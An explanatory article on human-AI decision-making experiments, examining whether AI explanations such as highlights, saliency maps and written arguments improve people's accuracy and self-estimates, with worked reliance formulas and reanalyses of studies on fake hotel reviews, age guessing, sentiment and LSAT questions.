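# Do AI explanations improve people's judgements? Measured accuracy and people's own estimates of it

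## How these experiments work and what they measure

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. A model estimates whether a borrower will repay a loan, or whether a scan shows a tumour, and a loan officer or a doctor decides what to do. Most such models are too complicated for anyone to see why they produced a particular answer, so a field of research known as explainable AI develops ways to explain their answers. The demand for explanations is partly legal. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a paper on how explanations affect people's view of their own abilities, notes that the European Union's AI Act requires explainability for some uses of AI.

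An explanation here is anything included with an AI's answer to show why the AI gave it, such as highlighted words, similar past cases or a written argument. Explanations are meant to help people notice when the AI's reasons are bad, so that they take its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Researchers test whether this happens by giving people questions, advice and explanations, then counting their correct answers. Some also ask participants how well they think they did.

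### What a participant does

A participant usually opens a web page, reads some instructions and works through a series of cases, or trials, each with a correct answer that only the researchers know. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 100 papers. The tasks included predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, whether borrowers would default, whether a beer review was positive and, in a couple of cases, what food an imaginary alien would like. The survey also found that experts seldom took part, even when the task called for expertise. That has not changed much. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, most of them from 2023 to 2025, and found that 20 used lay participants, with about 309 people in an average study. The findings in this literature are therefore mostly about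 online workers doing a job they have never done for a living.

In seven of those 22 experiments the researchers simulated the AI, which let them decide exactly when it would err. Researchers who use a real model can get much the same control by choosing the cases. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, picked ten visual puzzles for each group so that the AI had six right and four wrong. The AI's 60% accuracy therefore reflects their choice of puzzles and is little evidence of how good the model is at such puzzles in general.

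Experiments also differ in when participants see the AI's advice. In some, it is on the screen from the start. In others, participants answer alone first, then see the advice and may change their answer. Answering first lets researchers check whether the advice changed anything when someone's final answer matches the AI's. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance cannot be inferred on trials where the first answer already agreed with the AI's.

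The drawback is that people may hold on to their first answer after seeing the AI's advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) raise this worry in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, and add that in many real decisions people don't make a first attempt without the AI. They reanalysed data from an image-labelling experiment and found that people who had to answer first followed the AI less often and were less accurate than people who saw its advice at once.

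### The main kinds of explanation

The most common kind of explanation marks the parts of the input that most influenced the AI's prediction. If the AI predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan, these might be income and existing debts. For a text, the explanation highlights words, and for an image it colours regions. Some models directly provide a weight for each part of the input. For others, researchers use a separate method such as LIME or SHAP. LIME alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction. SHAP averages how much each feature adds to the prediction over all the orders in which the features could be added.

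An example-based explanation instead shows earlier borrowers with similar files and what happened to them. A rule-based one gives a condition under which the AI predicts repayment ("income above this level and no missed payments"), and a counterfactual one describes a change that would have flipped the prediction, such as a smaller loan. Written explanations give arguments for the answer in ordinary sentences. A language model can write them, and so can a human expert who had no part in producing the AI's answer.

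All of these can be local, meaning they explain one case. A global explanation describes how the model uses its inputs in general, for instance with a chart of how predicted repayment changes with income. People may study it before they see any cases.

A probability ("82% likely to repay") shows how confident the AI is but not why, so it does not count as an explanation here, although experimenters often test it alongside explanations. An explanation does not have to be true to count. LIME approximates a model's workings and can get them wrong, and a language model can write a fluent argument for a false answer.

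### Three groups, and the comparison that matters

The full design has three groups. One answers with no help, one sees only the AI's answer (the prediction-only condition), and one sees the AI's answer with an explanation. Researchers measure human accuracy, the share of trials on which the person's final answer is correct.

It is tempting to compare the explanation group with the people who had no help, since that looks like "with the system" against "without it". But the explanation group received two things, an answer and a reason, and the answer can be worth a great deal by itself. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people without help got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI support, of 20 people each, scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Anyone who compared only the written-explanation group with the unaided group would credit explanations with a gain of around 30 points.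 The prediction-only group had nearly all of that gain too, and the statistical tests found no difference among the four supported groups. (With 20 people in each, the tests could easily have missed a small one.)

So only the comparison between the prediction-only group and the explanation group isolates the effect of the explanation, and only if both groups otherwise get the same advice. This is hard to arrange. In the same experiment, the prediction-only group saw a mix of answers from two models, while each explanation group saw answers from one.

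Researchers also compare people's accuracy with the AI's own. When a person and an AI together score higher than either does alone, researchers call this complementary performance. A group can gain a lot from an explanation without reaching this level, and would then have scored higher by copying the AI every time.

### Where a score comes from

Human accuracy is the sum of two quite different achievements. On trials where the AI is right, the person has to go along with it. The share of those trials on which they do is the agreement rate. On trials where the AI is wrong, the person has to find the correct answer anyway, and the share on which they manage it is the recovery rate. Following the AI when it is wrong is overreliance. If p is the AI's accuracy, then:

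**human accuracy = p × agreement rate + (1 − p) × recovery rate**

This is arithmetic and holds in any experiment where every trial has one correct answer. In an invented example, participants judge 20 loans, each either repaid or not, and the AI is right about 15 of them, so p is 0.75. The table gives average results for four groups, two of which see different explanations.

| Group | Correct on the 15 trials where the AI is right | Correct on the 5 trials where the AI is wrong | Human accuracy |
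|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 8 | 3 | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Prediction only | 12 | 1 | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Explanation A | 15 | 0 | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Explanation B | 12 | 3 | 15 of 20 (75%) |

For the prediction-only group, the agreement rate is 12/15, or 80%, and the recovery rate is 1/5, or 20%. The formula gives 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%, which matches the group's 13 correct answers out of 20.

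Both explanations add ten points to the prediction-only score. With explanation B, people accept good advice as often as they do without an explanation and catch two more of the AI's errors, which is what advocates of explanations hope for. With explanation A, people copy the AI on every trial, so they catch none of its errors, and their score goes up because the AI is better at the task than they are.

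Real results usually mix the two effects. Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with logic questions from the US law-school admission test (LSAT), again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Written explanations from a language model raised the agreement rate from 62.5% to 89.2% and the recovery rate from 27.5% to 47.5%. Human accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. Of that 24-point gain, 16 points came from accepting more right answers (0.6 × 26.7) and 8 from catching more wrong ones (0.4 × 20). The second gain is more impressive, because persuasion alone would have lowered the recovery rate.

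### How persuasion alone raises accuracy

The effect of explanation A has a simple general form. Suppose a task has two options and an explanation makes people follow the AI more often by some amount d, whether the AI is right or wrong. The agreement rate rises by d. With only two options, everyone who rejects wrong advice lands on the correct answer, so the recovery rate falls by d. The change in accuracy is therefore

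**p × d − (1 − p) × d = (2p − 1)d**

which is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time. In the loan example people went from following 80% of all advice to following 100%, so d is 0.2, and (2 × 0.75 − 1) × 0.2 gives the ten points in the table. (The formula stops applying once people follow everything, since d cannot grow any further.)

Schoeffer and colleagues prove the same slope for the special case of people who cannot tell right advice from wrong at all. If such people follow 70% of the advice of an AI that is 70% accurate, their expected score is 58%. Following all of it would raise their expected score to 70%, the most they can expect without some ability to spot the AI's errors.

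The size of the effect depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If an explanation makes people follow the AI 20 percentage points more often, whether or not it is right, their accuracy rises by 16 points with an AI that is right 90% of the time, by 4 points with one that is right 60% of the time, and not at all at 50%. A merely persuasive explanation can therefore look very useful in an experiment with a very accurate AI. Accuracy can also rise when people follow the AI less. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a hypothetical explanation that raises accuracy from 50% to 60% while people go from following the AI 50% of the time to 30%, because they now follow it only where it is right.

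With more than two options, following more advice starts to help at an even lower AI accuracy. Overreliance does less harm because a person who rejects a wrong answer may pick another wrong one. If c is the chance that someone who rejects wrong advice then finds the right answer, the change in accuracy becomes (p − (1 − p)c)d. When there are four options and the person guesses among the other three, c is one third, and following more advice helps if the AI is right more than a quarter of the time.

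A higher score in the explanation group is therefore weak evidence that people judged the advice better. Researchers also need the agreement rate and the recovery rate, or another way to separate how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) count the disagreements in which people sided with the AI, then calculate what they would have scored had they sided with it equally often but on the best-chosen trials.

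Definitions vary between papers, which matters when comparing their numbers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, for example, counts overreliance only when a person starts with the correct answer and gives it up for wrong advice. The wider definition used here also includes people who accept wrong advice but would have made the same mistake alone.

### Asking people how well they did

None of these measures shows whether participants know how well they are doing, so researchers have to ask them. They do this in several ways, which are not interchangeable.

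One measure is trial confidence, in which people say how sure they are of each answer after giving it. Many studies use a five-point scale, which is enough to show whether confidence goes up or down. To detect overconfidence, researchers can use a percentage scale, because a mean rating of 4 out of 5 cannot be compared directly with an accuracy of 70%.

Another measure is a score estimate. At the end (occasionally at the start), the person says how many of the trials they got right, or expect to get right. Subtracting the real score gives the estimation gap, which is positive when people overestimate themselves. *Knowing (Not) to Know* gives the example of an estate agent who expects 75% of her price predictions to be accurate but gets two out of four right, so her gap is 75 − 50 = 25 percentage points.

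Researchers also need to compare groups on the gap between estimated and real scores. Suppose the prediction-only group in the loan example guesses that it got 14 out of 20 right and really got 13, while the group with explanation A guesses 18 and really got 15. The gap grows from 5 percentage points to 15, so the explanation has made people more accurate but worse at judging how accurate they are.

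Some researchers instead ask participants to rate how much the AI or its explanation improved their performance. This is hard to judge for someone who did the task only one way, because they don't know what they would have scored otherwise. Ratings of trust and understanding are even more common, but they are further from performance because they concern the AI. Lai and colleagues note that participants can report understanding a model well without being able to predict what it will do. Raees and Papangelis similarly distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from following advice, which is behaviour. A person can distrust a system and still follow it because they have no better option.

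Metacognition is people's monitoring of their own thinking, including their sense of whether an answer is right. Psychologists distinguish two ways that sense can be accurate. Calibration is how closely average confidence matches average accuracy. Resolution is how well confidence separates a person's correct answers from their wrong ones. A simple measure of resolution is average confidence on correct answers minus average confidence on wrong ones.

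A participant can do well on calibration and badly on resolution, or the reverse. Suppose a participant in the loan study gets 15 of 20 right and reports 75% confidence on every trial. Her calibration is perfect, and if asked to estimate her score, she will say 15 and have no estimation gap. But her resolution is zero. If she could send five files to a colleague for checking, she would have to pick them at random. Another participant also gets 15 right, but reports 95% confidence on each correct answer and 55% on each wrong one. Her average confidence is 85%, ten points above her accuracy, but the five files she would send are exactly the five she got wrong.

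## Spotting fake hotel reviews with a more accurate AI

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) reports an early experiment of this kind on a task where the AI is far better than people. Lai and Tan asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers invented the fake ones by imagining a stay at a Chicago hotel.

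The AI was a linear classifier, one of the simplest models that can do the job. It gives each word a weight based on how strongly the word is associated with genuine or fake reviews, then adds up the weights of the words in a review. It correctly classified 87% of the reviews that Lai and Tan had kept out of its training. People do no better than chance, and the useful clues are often odd. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), a follow-up with the same reviews, explains that the word "Chicago" is a sign of a fake because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of particular places in it.

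Each participant practised on three reviews, seeing the correct answer after each, and then judged 20 more. Each group of 80 people therefore made 1,600 judgements. Participants earned five cents a review plus two cents for every correct answer.

Some groups saw an explanation without the AI's label (its answer, "genuine" or "fake"). The explanation was either highlighting on the ten words with the largest weights or two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake. In the version of the highlighting that Lai and Tan call a heatmap, darker blue marked words with larger weights. The shading did not show whether a word counted towards genuine or fake, since that would have revealed the label. Other groups saw the label, alone or with an explanation, and one group saw the label with a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate.

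### Accuracy in each group

People with no help got 51.1% right, about the same as guessing. Lai and Tan report that explanations without the label raised this slightly, to 54.4% with similar reviews, 55.9% with plain highlights and 57.6% with the heatmap. The practice round may have contributed more to this small gain than the highlights did, and Lai and Tan suspect there might have been no gain without it. One of the practice reviews was a fake with many highlighted uses of "my", and a participant described looking for the same pattern afterwards.

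Accuracy was 61.9% with the label alone, 69.7% with the label and similar reviews, 72.5% with the label and heatmap, and 74.6% with the label and accuracy statement but no explanation. About half of the heatmap group's 21-point lead over unaided people came from the label. The other 10.6 points are the gain over the label alone, which is too large to put down to chance. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed the data and estimated gains of 10 points for the heatmap (95% confidence interval 7 to 13) and 8 points for the similar reviews (4 to 11).

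Explanations helped more here than in the visual puzzles, where written explanations made no detectable difference. The question is how people used the heatmap to gain those ten points.

### How much came from following the AI more

People who saw only the AI's label followed it on 64.4% of reviews. People who also saw the heatmap followed it on 78.7%, which is 14.3 points more, and their accuracy was 10.6 points higher. With two options and an AI that is right 87% of the time, the formula (2p − 1)d predicts the same gain, 0.74 × 14.3 = 10.6 points, if the heatmap simply made people more willing to follow any label, right or wrong.

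The agreement and recovery rates, which follow from figures that Lai and Tan gave in a talk on the study, point the same way.

| Group | Human accuracy | Agreement rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 61.9% | 65.1% | 40.0% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% | 79.4% | 25.9% |
| Label and stated accuracy | 74.6% | 81.1% | 30.2% |

With the heatmap, people accepted 14.3 points more of the right labels and 14.1 points more of the wrong ones, so they became no better at telling the two apart. The AI was wrong on only about 200 of the 1,600 judgements in each group, so the acceptance rates for wrong labels are rough. But an error of nine points in one of them would change overall accuracy by little more than one point. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from following a good classifier more often, rather than from better judgement.

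With a classifier that was right 60% of the time, the same change in behaviour would have added only about three points.

The group that read about the AI's accuracy did slightly better on both counts. Its members followed 79.6% of the labels. The formula predicts that this would bring a gain of about 11.2 points over the label alone, and they gained 12.7. The additional 1.5 points or so came from choosing better which labels to reject, although they saw no reasons for individual labels. They were also the fastest group, averaging 8.3 minutes, compared with about 11 minutes for all participants.

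Lai and Tan did not show the accuracy statement to people who saw explanations, to avoid pushing them too hard towards the AI's answer. This was reasonable, but it meant that the prediction-only group did not know how accurate the AI was. A plain sentence about accuracy might have produced some of the heatmap's benefit. In the follow-up, one group received a tutorial and then all the forms of help together (highlights, label, written guidelines and the accuracy statement). It did not do significantly better than a group that had only the tutorial and highlights coloured red for fake and green for genuine, and both scored around 70%. However, those colours nearly reveal the AI's label, so this comparison does not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

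People did not discriminate much between accuracy statements either. Lai and Tan told some groups, falsely, that the machine was right 70%, 60% or 50% of the time. Even people told "50%", which would make the machine's advice worthless, followed it more than people told nothing about accuracy. When the 50% was spelled out as being correct 5 out of 10 times, the share of labels they followed fell by about 10 points and their accuracy by about 7 points, again close to what the formula predicts.

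### Highlights chosen at random

If the heatmap worked mainly by making people more willing to follow the AI, a meaningless heatmap might have some of the same effect. Lai and Tan tested this by showing another group the label with a heatmap on randomly chosen words. This group followed the AI 73.4% of the time, less than the 78.7% with the real heatmap but nine percentage points more than with the label alone.

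Following the AI nine percentage points more often should raise accuracy by 6.7 points. Guo and colleagues estimate that the random heatmap actually raised it by 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 10. So highlights unrelated to the AI's reasons produced roughly two thirds of the real heatmap's benefit.

Lai and Tan take the remaining difference as a sign that the real highlights gave people something of value beyond a placebo effect. People clearly did react to which words were highlighted, but they reacted by following more labels, which may only be because the real highlights looked more sensible. With the real heatmap, they still accepted 74.1% of the wrong labels.

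Guo and colleagues are more hopeful about explanations on this task. They start from a proof that an explanation computed from a review and its label cannot help an ideal reasoner, who would already have extracted everything useful from the review. It can help real people, who miss things, and people judging fake reviews miss nearly everything. They therefore consider the hotel task a good place to look for benefits. They seem right about the potential, but they measure the benefit people actually got as the difference in accuracy with and without the explanation, which also counts any gain from persuasion. By this measure, the random heatmap improved accuracy by 7 points.

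Interviews from the follow-up suggest that people could not do more with the highlights because they didn't understand why the highlighted words mattered. All 12 interviewees who had trained on highlighted examples were confused about this, and made up their own reasons to help them remember the words. Someone who doesn't know why "Chicago" suggests a fake review can't tell when the word is not a sign of one.

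### Falling short of the AI

Anyone who followed every AI label would have scored 87% on average, but the best group scored more than 12 points lower. Out of every 100 labels, people with the heatmap rejected about 18 that were right and only about 3 that were wrong, which is hardly better than rejecting 21 at random.

People showed the same reluctance in another deception experiment, described in PsyPost's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*, where they scored 76% while working with a 90% accurate AI. In the hotel follow-up, however, 26 of the 320 people who had coloured highlights beat the AI on the 20 reviews they judged, compared with 2 of 480 in an experiment without any help during the test. Luck will account for some of the 26, because each person judged only 20 reviews.

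The hotel task is a poor test of whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes, because people who can barely do the task have little to check the AI against and do best by deferring to it. Choosing when to defer matters more in a task that the person and the AI are about equally good at.

### Faulty explanations and people's ages

Most people can guess someone's age from a photograph fairly well, and so can a neural network. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) had 1,058 online workers guess ages and directly tested whether a bad explanation makes people less likely to follow an AI's advice.

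Chu and colleagues' explanations were coloured regions on the photograph, known as saliency maps. The real maps mostly highlighted the eyes, the lines on the face, and the mouth and nose. The "spurious" maps came from a different network, trained on photographs edited so that the brightness of the background revealed the person's age. These maps often also highlighted the wall behind the person. The random maps were blobs near the edge of the picture. In the groups compared below, everyone who saw a map saw it beside a prediction from the same good network, so only the quality of the explanation differed.

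| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and real map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and spurious map | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 |

Seeing the AI's prediction helped, and none of the maps made a significant difference beyond that. Errors were smallest with real maps and largest with random ones, but the gaps were small. Another group saw random maps without being told how accurate the AI was, and its error was 8.0 years, the same as with the real maps. Chu and colleagues also got an error of 8.0 years without any explanation when they called the AI Pat, gave it a picture and said that it wasn't perfect.

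The measure of trust was the distance between a person's guess and the AI's prediction. Compared with guesses made with the prediction alone, guesses were about 0.4 years closer to the AI's with real maps and 0.5 years further away with either kind of faulty map, but none of these differences was significant. The margins of error are wide enough that random maps could have pushed guesses away by as much as a year and a half, so some loss of trust is possible. Any loss was still far smaller than one would expect when a map highlights a patch of wallpaper as the reason for the predicted age.

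People did notice the difference, rating the real maps 5.37 out of 7 for how understandable and reasonable they were, and the random ones 4.71. One person wrote that the AI had done a poor job of recognising faces, but that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

Random highlights made people follow the hotel classifier more, while random maps had no clear effect on how closely people followed the age predictions. One likely reason is that everyone in the main age groups who saw a prediction had also read how well the AI performed. The hotel participants who saw only a label had not. Without that information, people may take any sign of how the AI chose its label, even a fake one, as evidence that it is competent.

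### What the hotel participants thought they had scored

At the end, Lai and Tan asked people how many of the 20 reviews they had judged correctly. About 42% chose the right answer, 18% overestimated their score and 40% underestimated it. This was surprising because earlier research had found that people overrate their ability to detect lies.

The answers came in bands, however: 0–5, 6–10, 11–15 and 16–20. Someone who believes she got 15 but got 11 counts as correct, although her estimation gap is 20 percentage points, while someone who believes he got 11 but got 10 counts as overestimating, with a gap of 5. Nobody can calculate an average estimation gap from such data, and even if most people underestimated slightly, a few could have overestimated by a lot.

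The bands can also misclassify people who are guessing, because the line between 10 and 11 falls right beside the score they should expect. Suppose everyone in the unaided group tossed a coin for each review and, knowing they were guessing, ticked 6–10. By chance, 57% would score in that band, 41% higher and 2% lower. The 41% would count as having underestimated themselves, even though they had judged their chances perfectly.

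That cannot be the full explanation for people who saw labels, whose average scores were well above 10. The published percentages pool participants who had very different kinds of help, so they don't show whether an explanation changed the gap between people's estimates and their actual scores. But some underestimates were large. One participant estimated that he had got 6–10 right when he had got 15, and wrote, "I don't feel certain on any of my choices". He may have been judging how hard he found the reviews, which is a poor guide to a score that depends on an AI's help.

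## When the person and the AI are about equally good

On the hotel reviews, people would have done better to copy the AI every time. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the same was true of other experiments in which explanations had seemed to help. In one, people predicting strangers' income categories scored 65% alone and 73% with the AI's help, but the AI scored 75% by itself. In another, the AI's help cut people's average error in guessing house prices from $331,000 to $232,000, but the AI's own average error was $200,000.

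Bansal and colleagues therefore set up tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Copying the AI would barely improve their accuracy, so they had to catch its mistakes to do much better.

### Beer, books and law-school questions

Participants judged whether beer reviews or Amazon book reviews were positive or negative, or answered four-option logic questions from the LSAT. The AI was RoBERTa, a language model the researchers had trained further for each task. In a pilot, people working alone got 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions right. On the main study's questions, the AI got 84% of each set of reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right.

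The main study had 1,626 participants, about 100 in each group. Each person judged 50 reviews or answered 20 LSAT questions, saw the AI's advice from the start, and learned the correct answer after each one. On the reviews, people earned a bonus only if they got more than 90% right, so they could not earn it by copying the AI.

One group had no help. The prediction-only group saw the AI's answer and a percentage for its confidence. For the reviews, the explanation groups saw all of that plus one of these:

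- highlights, made with LIME, on the words that most favoured the AI's answer
- highlights for both answers, in two colours
- "adaptive" highlights, which covered both answers when the AI's confidence was below about 89% and only the AI's answer otherwise
- adaptive highlights that one of the researchers had picked by hand, to see whether better explanations would do more

Bansal and colleagues found no automatic method that could explain answers to the LSAT questions, so one of them wrote explanations of at most two sentences each, with the help of a prep book. The book explained only the correct answers, so the researcher came up with an argument for each wrong one.

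On the beer reviews, people got 82% right alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. The AI alone got 84%, so people and the AI did better together than either did alone, even without an explanation. With added highlights explaining the AI's answer, people got 88%. On the other two tasks too, every group with AI help did better than both the AI alone and unaided people, and no explanation significantly improved on showing just the AI's answer and confidence.

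Guo and colleagues reanalysed the review data and found that a useful gain was unlikely, which a non-significant difference alone does not rule out. The table gives their estimates of how much each explanation changed accuracy, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation | Beer reviews | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights for the AI's answer | −1 (−2 to 0) | +1 (0 to 2) |
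| Highlights for both answers | −2 (−3 to −1) | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| Adaptive highlights | −1 (−2 to 0) | +1 (0 to 2) |
| Adaptive highlights picked by hand | 0 (−1 to 1) | 0 (−1 to 1) |

Even the most favourable of these intervals stops at two points.

One reason may be that the confidence percentage was already a good guide to the AI's mistakes. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 it was more confident about and 18 of the other 25. Suppose someone used that percentage alone to decide when to copy the AI, copying it on the more confident half and working alone on the rest with the usual 82% accuracy. They would have scored 89%, the same as the prediction-only group on the beer reviews. The match is probably partly luck, since only 22% of the participants whose comments the researchers analysed mentioned using the confidence figure.

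### Why persuasion did not raise accuracy

Highlights supporting the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the highlights lowered accuracy on the beer reviews, and the written explanations lowered it on the LSAT questions. These losses are rough estimates because each person saw only seven or eight wrong answers from the AI.

By the formula (2p − 1)d, following the AI 10 points more often should have raised accuracy on the beer reviews by 6.8 points, much as it helped in the hotel experiment. Accuracy did not rise, so people must have lost at least as much on the AI's eight wrong answers as they gained on its 42 right ones. This requires the recovery rate to fall by more than five points for every point that the agreement rate rises. That is plausible when people already accept nearly all the right answers, because more persuasion can then mainly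 affect how they respond to the wrong ones.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book, people who saw highlights for its answer did about 5 points better than people who saw only its answer and confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on books themselves, so participants learned from the feedback to discount its advice. About 30% of the book participants said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the LSAT questions.

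The adaptive highlights were meant to make people doubt the AI at the right moments, and they partly succeeded. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure. But it was right on 18 of those 25 reviews, so doubting it more on all of them loses more correct answers than it gains. The highlights did not help people tell which seven the AI had got wrong.

### Checking an answer instead of solving the task

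Fok and Weld (2023), two members of the same team, argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation can produce complementary performance only if it lets a person verify the AI's answer. In their clearest example, the AI determines whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If it gives only the answer, a person can either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall.

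Computer science has many problems like this, where finding a solution takes very long but checking one is quick. A failed check often rules out only the solution that was checked. If a path crosses a wall, for example, there may still be another way out.

Highlighting the text behind an AI's answer can let a person check the answer on one task but not on another. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to check the answer. If the question is whether a film review is positive, the AI might say yes and highlight the opening, which praises the special effects, even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words are positive, so the person would have to read the whole review to discover that the answer is wrong.

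Fok and Weld see two reasons why such explanations seldom expose errors. An AI can be wrong for a reason that sounds sensible, as with the film review. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices the bad reason may then reject a correct answer. Even someone who avoids that mistake still has to solve the task from scratch. A faithful explanation, one that accurately describes how the AI reached its answer, has both problems, so they think explainable AI researchers have put too much effort into making explanations faithful.

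How much a perfect check would be worth is easy to work out. If a person can always tell whether the AI is right, and otherwise answers alone with accuracy h, then:

**human accuracy = p + (1 − p) × h**

In an example from Fok and Weld, a person who is 80% accurate alone works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. The formula gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, so even an AI this inaccurate helps slightly if the person can check its answers. For the beer reviews, the formula gives 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.82 = 97%, assuming that the reviews the AI got wrong were no harder for people than the others. The groups actually scored around 89%.

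As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanations did not let people check the AI's answer, and people and AI together never beat the better of the two alone. In five, the explanations did let people check the answer, and people and AI together always beat the better of the two. The remaining three results include both kinds of task in the Bansal experiment, where people and AI together also beat the better of the two, but did so just as well without explanations.

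This is less clear-cut than it looks. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed a check, and the results were already public when they did. One of their five successes is a trivia game that Bansal and colleagues, including both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed as a case without complementary performance because the AI outplayed top trivia players. I would put more weight on experiments that deliberately vary how much effort checking takes.

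### When checking is worth the effort

A check has to be cheap as well as possible. Suppose a correct answer is worth b to a person, solving the task costs effort s, checking an explanation costs effort c, and both always give the right result. Someone who checks every answer, and solves the task only when the AI turns out to be wrong, does better than someone who solves every task if:

**c < p × s**

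and better than someone who simply copies the AI if:

**c < (1 − p) × (b − s)**

If an AI is right 84% of the time, checking its answer is better than solving the problem oneself as long as checking takes less than 84% of the effort of solving. Checking is much harder to justify when the alternative is copying the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues paid participants five cents for each correct review, so, leaving the bonuses aside, checking every answer could earn them at most 0.16 × 5 = 0.8 cents more per review than copying. This gain shrinks as the AI improves.

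Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this kind of reasoning in five maze experiments with 731 participants and a simulated AI. They varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much people earned. All three affected overreliance, and in some conditions explanations reduced it compared with the AI's answer alone. They conclude that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against what they would gain. On this view, people who ignore explanations may be using their time sensibly. However, few jobs are like solving a maze, which is close to the ideal task for checking an AI's answer.

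### What a perfectly rational reader could gain

Guo and colleagues start from the ideal reader in their proof, whom no explanation can help. She knows how often every combination of case, AI answer and truth occurs, and always picks the best answer her information allows. Her score is therefore an upper limit for real people, and the gap between her score and theirs is how much they could still gain.

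For example, suppose half of a set of reviews are positive, so the ideal reader scores 50% without reading any. With the full text, she scores 95%. If she sees only the answers that people gave without explanations, she scores 85%. Those answers therefore already capture 35 of the 45 points available from the text, leaving ten. If she sees the highlights alongside people's answers, still without the text, she scores 86%, so the highlights supply one of the ten missing points. Any further benefit must come from prompting people to use the text better. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) likewise values a piece of information by what it adds for an idealised decision-maker who already has other information.

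Guo and colleagues estimate that the explanations for the beer and book reviews added almost nothing to what people's own answers contained, except for the highlights for the AI's answer on the book reviews. For the hotel reviews, the real heatmap and the similar reviews supplied roughly 26% to 39% of the information people were missing. They argue that researchers could have learned this before testing any explanations by first collecting answers from people who saw no explanations. The percentages are approximate because no two reviews are alike, so the calculation has to group similar texts.

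Guo and colleagues reject the claim that an explanation must let people verify the AI's answer. Information can also help by prompting people to use what they already know. For example, telling a doctor that the AI is often wrong doesn't let her verify its answer in a particular case, but it could lead her to rely on her own examination of the patient.

That objection is fair, but the two arguments conflict less than it suggests. The ideal reader would solve any maze at a glance, so a drawn path doesn't help her. It helps real people by saving them effort, which her score doesn't measure. Fok and Weld are concerned with whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone, which the hotel participants never did. The ideal reader is most useful for deciding whether a task leaves people anything to gain, while how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer is a better guide to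 which explanation to give them.

### Two suggested answers with reasons

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer kind of help on harder questions. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The questions covered long stories, obscure facts, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. Overall, the AI got 68.9% of the questions right, while the human participants' majority answer was right on 49.9%.

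Xu and colleagues gave help only on questions where the AI was least confident, and on these its accuracy was closer to people's. On the 122 questions in the final test, the AI got 37.7% right and individual people got 28.4% right alone. The help showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a brief explanation of each.

| Questions | No help | Two answers with explanations | Gain in points (95% interval) |
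|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 (6 to 29) |
| AI wrong (76) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 (−2 to 13) |
| All (122) | 28.4% | 38.3% | 9.9 |

The gains are measured against people who had no help. No group saw the two answers without explanations, so the explanations may have contributed nothing to the gains. The overall score of 38.3% is also only 0.6 percentage points above the AI's own score.

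Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the 46 of 122 questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on the rest, so about two thirds of the overall gain came from questions the AI got right (46/122 × 17.4 = 6.6 points). Xu and colleagues take the difference between the two gains as a sign of overreliance. When the AI was wrong, 61% of responses still adopted one of its suggestions, and 22% of those were correct, presumably because the AI's other suggestion was sometimes right. Responses that rejected the suggestions were correct 28.9% of the time.

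The evidence for overreliance is weaker than it seems, because the two intervals overlap and the difference between the gains could be due to chance. People with help also did no worse than people without it on the cases the AI got wrong. If the AI had persuaded them of a single wrong answer, their score on those cases should have been lower. Seeing two candidate answers may have protected them a little, though participants tended to favour whichever came first.

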